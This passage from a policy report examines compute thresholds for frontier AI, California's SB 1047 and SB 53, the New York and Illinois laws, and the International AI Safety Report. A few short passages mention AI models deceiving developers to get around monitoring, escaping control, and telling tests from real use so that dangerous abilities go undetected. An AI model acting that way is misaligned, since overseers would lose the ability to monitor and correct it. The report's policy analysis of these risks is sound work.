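How Sacks, an official in the administration that revoked the original order, argued against the bill matters more to the history of the definition than who wins the argument. He said that Anthropic had put the threshold in the wrong place. He did not say that compute was the wrong thing to count or that "frontier" was a bogus category. He was arguing in the definition's own terms, though this falls short of adopting it, since he was opposing a bill and not proposing one.

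### How the test is ageing

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above each compute threshold. It started with the size of the largest training run, which depends on investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. The median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

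In a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and few developers stay near the frontier, the count reaches about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In an aggressive scenario, it reaches 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. These totals exclude unannounced models and count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

The same thing is happening at the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) applies its own forecasting model to Epoch AI's data. Its central forecast is that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028.

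The latest counts look much lower than this. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Yet Epoch AI's own list from about a year earlier had 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 more that might have been. A model's training compute doesn't fall after it is trained, so the drop must come from the way people counted. Of the 33 estimates, Epoch AI rated only nine as high-precision and called ten speculative. If leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, three is almost certainly too few for the upper group as well. Companies have become more secretive, and the public count is getting less useful as more laws depend on compute thresholds.

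Over time, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen). At the eight-month rate, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a developer in early 2026 could have used about 10^25 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 at the time of Biden's order. The estimate covers only text prediction, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or slower.

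Distillation is a more direct way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a large model at great expense, then uses its answers to train a much smaller one, which gains many of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the training operations. The law at least covers the larger model if the same company makes both, but a compute threshold may not cover a developer that trains a small model on answers bought from someone else's commercial service.

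The third change is that models can do more of their computing after training. Reasoning models take many intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often get better results by letting them work for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example wrote a million tokens to solve one hard problem, it would use about 10^18 operations. That is one sixty-millionth of its training compute, and none of the laws in the table would count it. Two companies could use identical models, one for quick replies and the other for days of work on a single task, and have the same legal status. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, training compute also becomes a poorer guide to a model's total cost.

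The growing number of models is likely to make 10^26 too low soon, since a category meant for a few leading models would contain hundreds. Greater efficiency is also likely to make it too high, since a dangerous model could fall below it. LawAI told California's working group on frontier AI that a threshold may come to cover too much, too little or both at once.

Which error matters more depends on what the category is for. If "frontier" means the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models use more compute, but if it means models that could cause severe harm, the threshold should fall as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less compute. In 2023 one number could serve both meanings, because the largest models were also the only ones that anybody expected to be dangerous soon, but legislators who update the number will have to choose between them.

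### A filter or a measure of risk

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, is the fullest defence of such thresholds. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argue that it is the best available first filter, because it tends to rise with capability, developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. It also tracks cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on organisations that can afford to comply. They propose closer scrutiny for models above the threshold, such as requiring developers to notify the regulator and have the models tested. They warn against using compute alone to choose safeguards, and argue that the test results should decide which ones a model needs.

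Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI and had co-written the July 2023 paper, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also from 2024. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main argument is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, thanks to better data and training methods. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the older Falcon model, which had 180 billion. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and saw little scientific justification for the specific numbers governments had picked.

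The two positions have much in common. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with the distribution of recent models, combined with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler wanted regular updates and additional metrics. They differ mostly on how much harm a bad filter does before regulators update it. Heim and Koessler have the better case where crossing the threshold leads only to reporting and testing, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork. Hooker's objection is stronger where legislators attach the heavy duties directly to the threshold, or where officials assume that anything below it is safe. Newsom raised the second concern in his veto message, warning that SB 1047 "could give the public a false sense of security".

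By this standard, most of the laws use compute sensibly. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption. Anthropic's draft bill also separates the two questions. Compute would determine which models the bill covers, but the government could block one only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). SB 53 has less protection against risky models that the compute filter misses. An early draft would have required California's attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to create catastrophic risks, but legislators dropped the clause.

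### What could replace it

The obvious alternative is to test models for dangerous capabilities, which are closer than compute to what worries people. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, to write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover an efficient small model and exclude a large but harmless one.

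Replacing compute thresholds with capability tests would also bring back the problem that the thresholds solved. Officials would have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and what score is too high, and they would need new tests when models outgrew the old ones. A low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit what the model can do. Somebody would also have to decide which of the thousands of available models to test, and compute would again be the simplest guide. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage, after a compute threshold has selected the models, than as a replacement for the threshold.

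Legislators can instead define which companies a law covers. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), with annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. They reason that many risks come from what a company does as a whole, including experiments on models it never releases, so it makes little sense to begin with one model's training run. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, comes close to this approach, with tests based on spending rather than FLOP. CSIS explains that it would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over the previous year, and would apply to any of those models that cost more than $5 million.

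A spending or revenue test spares small firms, which answers Sacks's objection, and a company can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But revenue is a poor sign of what a company can build. A company with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale has no revenue, so under SB 53 it would escape the strictest duties even if it had trained the world's most capable model. Spending is a better sign, but it is harder to verify for a foreign company or one whose parent does many other things.

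A third possibility is to keep a compute threshold but set it relative to the largest training run. Epoch AI projected that by 2030 only about 11 notable models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run, compared with the 235 above a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. A relative threshold would keep the category small even if training runs grow to a thousand times the compute of the largest 2025 models, as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects.

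This would make the rule less predictable, because a developer planning a training run would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they try to keep secret. Older models that were still dangerous would also drop out, as under any relative definition. The EU has a partial solution. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to reflect better algorithms or hardware by delegated act, a procedure for changing technical details without passing a new law. It has had this power since 2024 but has not changed the figure. California requires only an annual review, after which legislators would have to change the number themselves. LawAI had warned that mechanisms for updating the definition tend to be left out of bills unless someone champions them.

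## Catastrophic risk in US state law: a vetoed bill whose definition survived

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills to address the danger that an advanced AI model might kill many people or cause enormous damage. Legislators in New York and Illinois have since copied much of SB 53. SB 1047 is therefore the clearest example in AI policy of a failed bill whose definition of the problem survived.

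### What SB 1047 would have required

Developers would have had duties at every stage of a model's life. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), set out these steps:

1. Before training a model, the developer protects it against theft, makes sure it can shut the model down completely, and publishes a safety and security protocol.
2. Before releasing the model or putting it to use, the developer tests whether it could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone to cause one, and adds safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remains, the developer may not release it.
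3. From 2026, an outside auditor checks the developer's compliance every year. The developer also reports safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train such a model, and be able to cut them off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute threshold. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

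The bill's definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A last clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

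Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned that businesses might leave California, and that Nancy Pelosi, one of the state's most powerful members of Congress, had urged Newsom not to sign. Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and said it matched safety commitments many companies had already made. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms the bill described and that this was "not science fiction at all".

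In California, outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill. A statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the sponsors of SB 1047. The fund is an affiliate of the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The fund's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the veto a "gamble with the public's safety" but said that the bill had inspired a national movement.

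### What the veto rejected

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill determined which models it covered and to what it required of them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do.

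He accepted, however, that the harm needed to be addressed. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve". He also credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Weiss argued that a definition can have effects of this kind whether or not a law passes, and the politician who vetoed this bill acknowledged one.

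Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do little to explain why he signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so it does even less about small, dangerous models. It considers where people use a system no more than SB 1047 did. Legislators answered his concern about small models only with a yearly review of the definitions and a finding that they might need another law later. They did far more to address the burden on developers and the lack of evidence.

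### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its findings in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio were among the draft's many reviewers. The group took no position on any particular bill.

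The group's approach was "trust but verify". It argued that policymakers should draw on developers' knowledge, since developers know most about their own models, but that outsiders should be able to check what the companies claim. It supported this with historical cases, such as tobacco companies' suppression of independent research on their products, which left consumers with less choice and led to expensive lawsuits.

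Bommasani and colleagues also argued that evidence should include simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. If officials could act only on past harms, they could do nothing about catastrophes until one had occurred. The group observed that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. To keep this broader standard from justifying rules against any imaginable danger, they advised policymakers to ask about marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine.

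The California Report on Frontier AI Policy reported that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the veto, and even since its March 2025 draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, which is one reason to want outside checks.

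The group called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommended letting officials replace the metric as well as update the number, and pointed to the EU's longer list of criteria. Its examples of frontier models include DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, a model far below the compute threshold in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), also lists R1 as a frontier model, although the bill would not cover R1.

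### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

SB 1047 had the word "frontier" in its title, but its duties applied to a "covered model". In the text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, "frontier model" became the legal term and "catastrophic risk" replaced "critical harm". A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and comes from a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
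- The model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

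If a model gave bad medical advice that contributed to 60 deaths in separate homes over a year, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The death toll would be high enough, but the deaths would not come from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not on the law's list of causes.

The new wording also leaves out some dangers that the earlier bill covered. SB 1047 included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure even if the model only provided precise instructions. SB 53 lists a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a hacker who followed a model's instructions to black out a city would seem to fall outside the definition. SB 53 also omits the earlier bill's general clause on other grave harms.

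CSIS credits SB 53 with adding loss of control, and the law did add it to the listed causes of catastrophic risk. But SB 1047 had already counted a model's autonomous behaviour and the "escape" of its weights as safety incidents if they made a critical harm more likely. SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

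The remedy changed much more than the harm did. The table compares SB 1047 with the three state laws that followed.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | Over 50 people or $1 billion | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Loss of control | A type of incident | A listed risk | A listed risk | A listed risk |
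| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duties on compute providers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

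The Assembly committee lists more than a dozen ways legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also specified that falls in share prices do not count toward the $1 billion in damage. One of the law's findings repeats a sentence from the California Report about the "key instruments" for transparency but leaves out third-party evaluations. The law therefore keeps much less of the report's case for verifying companies' disclosures than of its case for trusting them.

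Besides disclosure, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, which turns the kind of voluntary promise companies made in Seoul into a legal duty. The company still writes the framework, though, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other business associations said they would oppose it unless it was amended further. An earlier version had passed the state Senate 37 to 0. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

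### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The first version of that bill was stricter, requiring outside audits and barring developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The amendment, printed in the New York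 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the first version and replaced it with text that includes California's statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", with one conjunction changed.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The Act defines catastrophic risk in almost exactly the same words as California, but goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later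 ones.

The auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could still pass. The audit nevertheless goes further than SB 53, under which a developer only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators. From 2027 Illinois will also bar large developers from operating frontier models in the state unless they file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. This looks a little like the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023, except that officials do not decide whether a model is safe enough.

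### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared these laws with SB 1047, two pending state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine called for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. CSIS describes this as agreement on how to govern a model.

The nine frameworks differed in what they governed. SB 1047 placed duties on compute providers, unlike most of the others. The EU's rules cover smaller models and a wider set of risks, including manipulation, and treat a single death or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident. The American bills set much higher thresholds for harm. In this report's terms, governments largely agree on the implied remedy but still disagree about the boundary test and the harm.

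This agreement is less impressive than nine independent decisions would be, because six of the frameworks are American state bills whose drafters borrowed from one another. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after SB 53 became law. The agreement also does not mean that the remedy works. CSIS cites a rating of companies' risk management by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the best company scored 34%.

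CSIS also misstates the usual reporting deadline in Illinois as 15 days. The enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

### The definition or the milder remedy

SB 1047 may have returned as SB 53 because politicians who had accepted its definition of the problem, that AI might cause a catastrophe, needed to be seen doing something about it. Or the definition may hardly have mattered, and the bill returned only because its remedy had become mild enough for industry to accept.

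The order of events partly supports the first explanation. Newsom accepted the harm as a problem in his veto message, so the later, milder remedy cannot be why he accepted it. A mild remedy also doesn't explain why legislators chose this harm, since asking companies to publish plans for preventing discrimination or job losses would have cost about the same. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on other AI risks in the month before the veto, so rival definitions were available and popular.

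New York is better evidence for the second explanation. Its legislators passed a strict bill and then a mild one, both about catastrophic harm, and only the mild one will take effect. The comparison is imperfect, because by then Hochul could also point to the benefit of matching California. But CSIS also finds that, across the states, the strictest proposals have failed and those closest to companies' existing practice have become law. Support for the mild version has also spread beyond the original coalition. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

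*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce lobbying campaign against the Illinois bill. The audits stayed in the bill anyway, which makes it hard to believe that only a painless remedy can pass. However, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the campaign, so the opposition was weaker than it might have been.

The definition seems to have determined what the laws covered, and governors seem to have signed them because the remedy was milder. These two factors are not fully separate, because legislators narrowed both the definition and the duties to satisfy opponents. Models had also become more capable since 2024, which gave politicians a new reason to act.

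OpenAI fought SB 1047 but did not join the opposition to a later bill with compulsory audits. It may have come to accept the definition. It may also have seen little to lose if Illinois asked for the same frontier AI framework it already has to write for California, and preferred complying with one definition to complying with several.

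## The International AI Safety Report as the work of an epistemic community

The *International AI Safety Report* has a section each on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which US state laws list as causes of catastrophic risk. Governments asked for this scientific review at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. A minister who cites it can present a contested account of what is wrong with AI as the view of a hundred experts. Political scientists have a theory about when such experts change policy and when they only make it look respectable.

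### Haas's criteria

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge". Its members share four things:

1. principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act
2. causal beliefs about what produces the problems in their field, and so about what a policy could change
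3. tests of validity, meaning agreed ways of weighing and checking knowledge
4. a policy enterprise, a set of practices they apply to those problems because they think people will be better off

Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they share methods but not values, although the Keynesians among them might be one. Interest groups often share values and aims, but Haas distinguishes them from epistemic communities by how they respond when the facts contradict their position. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, whereas lobbyists would continue.

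Haas expected such a community to matter most under uncertainty, when officials don't understand a problem well enough to know what their own interests are. Officials often ask for help only after a crisis. The experts need professional reputations to gain access, and positions inside ministries and international secretariats to keep their influence. They also need to agree, because politicians tend to settle an issue on political grounds when the experts split into factions.

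Officials may also consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to share the blame if it fails. Haas thought experts invited for these reasons could still move policy towards goals the officials had not intended.

The protection of the ozone layer is the best-known example. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes how atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered evidence that these chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Atmospheric scientists employed in industry stood by their findings even though these went against their company's immediate economic needs, which makes the episode harder to explain by material interests alone.

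Haas asks researchers who want to demonstrate a community's influence to identify its members and their beliefs, trace what they did, and work out which realistic outcomes they prevented. Haas also asks for a comparison between countries and periods in which the community was active and others in which it was not. Few researchers have done all of this. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research looks only at groups of scientists and at single cases.

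### Who writes the report

The series began with an interim report in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. The first edition covered evidence up to early December 2024, and Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3 test results, which arrived later that month. The team therefore published two shorter updates in late 2025. *International AI Safety Report*, an encyclopedia article on the series, describes the October update as covering reasoning models and new evidence that AI systems were difficult to monitor and control.

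| Edition | Experts | Who nominated panel members | United States on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Yes |
| First, January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Yes |
| Second, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | No |

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24 draft the text under Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers take up the comments "where appropriate".

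Governments take part by each nominating one representative to the panel, which gives "technical feedback only" and has no veto. Officials often say that over 30 countries and international organisations took part; the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the number of countries as 29. Nominating a representative does not mean endorsing the report, since its disclaimer notes that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

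The United States is the only country that signed the Bletchley Declaration but has no representative on the 2026 panel. China still has one, and Mexico and New Zealand, which did not sign, have joined. The US absence has had less effect on who supplies the science. The writers include researchers from Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the companies that reviewed the draft include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the US government, which has legal authority over most of the leading developers, no longer has its own nominee who can tell it that they checked the text.

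Britain has the strongest institutional position. According to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the UK government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Of the 14 people listed as secretariat staff, nine work at the Institute and five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. Haas expected experts to make their influence last by gaining positions in bodies of this kind, but here the government created the body and invited the experts to join.

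### What the report defines as the problem

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "general-purpose AI", which Bengio and colleagues define as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They focus on the most capable ones but set no threshold in FLOP or any other unit. They still use "frontier" to describe where risks arise. This approach suits a scientific review, which doesn't have to establish whether a law applies to a particular company.

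All the editions sort the harms into three categories. Malicious use covers harm that someone intends, such as fraud or an attempt to make a pathogen. Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Systemic risks, a term the EU uses in a different sense, come from the spread of AI through society, even when each system works as it should.

In Deborah Stone's terms, the first category is an intentional causal story and the second is mostly an inadvertent one. The scheme groups harms by cause rather than severity, so loss of control appears beside ordinary unreliability under the modest heading of malfunctions. A reader who finds AI escaping human control far-fetched can still accept that heading, because software failures are familiar.

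The headings stayed the same between the two full editions, but their contents did not.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
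| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The report kept all of its malicious-use risks. It no longer lists bias among the malfunctions, and it lists two systemic risks instead of six, one of which is new. Four of its eight sections on risk now correspond to the four dangerous capabilities in the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The section on loss of control is the longest of the eight.

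After a consultation, the report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio's foreword explains that uncertainty is high there and careful analysis is most useful, and that the report should complement the work of a new United Nations panel, which has a broader scope. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Bletchley Declaration had already distinguished safety risks at the frontier from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

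Dividing the topics between two reports is sensible if ministers read both. If they read only the one with "safety" in its title, they will come away thinking that AI safety covers pathogens and hacking but not biased hiring systems. Uncertainty also doesn't consistently explain which topics were kept. The International AI Safety Report has a section on scams and fake sexual images, which it describes as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are.

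In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised some of the issues that the report's scope left out. He wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is also essential.

The writers are not allowed to recommend policies, which probably makes it easier for them to agree. Haas mentions John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the postwar settlement, in which the experts managed to agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". China and the United States also could not easily have nominated experts to the same panel in 2024 if its purpose had been to endorse a law.

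Remedies are nevertheless easy to find in the report. The last of its three chapters covers risk management, with sections on company practices, technical safeguards, openly released models and society's resilience. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make such practices legal requirements. Vaishnaw concluded from the report that testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments were practical ways to reduce serious failures. Companies promised these same remedies in Seoul. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". A list of existing practices helps define the alternatives even if it recommends none of them.

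### The evidence dilemma

The report's most distinctive idea is what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", which goes back to the January 2025 edition. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Several companies faced this problem in 2025. Nobody had shown that their new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, but the companies' tests could not rule it out, so the companies released the models with extra safeguards. The tests have since become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability may go undetected.

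As part of a problem definition, the dilemma changes what officials have to prove. A minister who accepts it can justify a measure such as mandatory testing without a disaster or even clear evidence of danger. But the dilemma doesn't identify which dangers deserve such a measure, so officials still need something like the California working group's question about marginal risk. Someone who accepts the dilemma can also still vote to wait if they think premature regulation is the worse mistake.

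People who repeat this dilemma tend to leave out its second side, the risk of acting too soon. On its web page for the *Preliminary Report*, for example, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence challenge" in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

UN India's *AI explained*, a summary of the panel's findings, does use the term "evidence dilemma", but for the worry that the technology will have changed before enough data exists.

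### Do the contributors form an epistemic community?

Bengio and colleagues want institutions to respond to risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood, but few people would disagree with that, and more specific shared values are hard to find. The contributors' priorities differ widely. At least nine of the 33 writers work for organisations concerned mainly with advanced AI and its risks, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But Sayash Kapoor, another of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are computer scientists known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do. The economist Daron Acemoglu, also a senior adviser, is best known in this field for work on automation and jobs.

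Causal beliefs are the clearest obstacle to applying Haas's label. Contributors largely agree on how a person might misuse a model, but not on loss of control. The January 2025 edition recorded a broad consensus that the systems of the time could not cause it, but expert opinion on whether it would occur in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. Publishing the disagreement was honest, but it means governments cannot learn from the report whether their main fear is justified.

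By Haas's reasoning, politicians should then decide the matter on political grounds. They have mostly decided to include loss of control, which appears in the Seoul ministers' statement, the EU's Code of Practice, three American state laws and Andy Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact. Either officials thought the possibility of such severe harm was reason enough to include it, or a smaller and more united group of experts persuaded them by another route.

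The contributors come closer to sharing tests of validity. They accept published research, experiments on models and reviews of each other's drafts. For the 2026 edition they added scenarios and forecasts prepared with the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. People who want proof from harms that have already happened will give forecasts much less weight. The evidence dilemma is an argument about what should count as enough evidence, and many of the contributors who described it had a side in that argument.

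The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it formally has no policy enterprise, but its contributors often do. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who belong to its writing group, are the first two authors listed on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the Safety Report, chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice. Markus Anderljung and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar informally reviewed the Safety Report.

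Haas expected officials to seek advice, sometimes for political reasons, so the government mandate counts less against the label than it may seem to. The order of events is a bigger difficulty, because governments had settled on their main worries at Bletchley before the panel existed, and the 2026 edition quotes their declaration to explain its focus. Governments adopted a definition that researchers had largely supplied, then asked a larger group of researchers to review the evidence.

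The report as a whole therefore fits Haas's definition badly. The smaller network of AI safety researchers credited repeatedly in it, and in codes and state reports, fits much better. These researchers share a concern about severe harm, a broad account of how it might happen and a programme of testing and disclosure. Through the report, economists, sceptics and government nominees have also checked the network's claims, though that doesn't make the claims correct. Haas said explicitly that his approach concerns experts' political influence, not whether their advice is right.

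### Citation and influence

The report did not originate the definitions in the EU AI Act or SB 1047, because it came out too late. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's tests for systemic risk five months before the interim report came out, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before the first full edition. The report could have confirmed these definitions or helped them last.

The report's influence on later measures is harder to judge. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both followed the first edition and cover similar dangers, but their drafters could have taken those dangers from the Act's own recital or from SB 1047. Some of the same people also advised on several of the texts. If Bommasani or Bengio had carried an idea from one document to the next, the wording would be similar even without the report.

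Officials cite the report. Peter Kyle did so in his February 2025 statement on the renamed AI Security Institute. His government had commissioned the report, so his citation mostly shows that ministers found it useful for defending a decision. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page updated in June 2026, summarises the findings, names Australia's panel member and repeats that the report makes no policy recommendations, but announces no measures in response.

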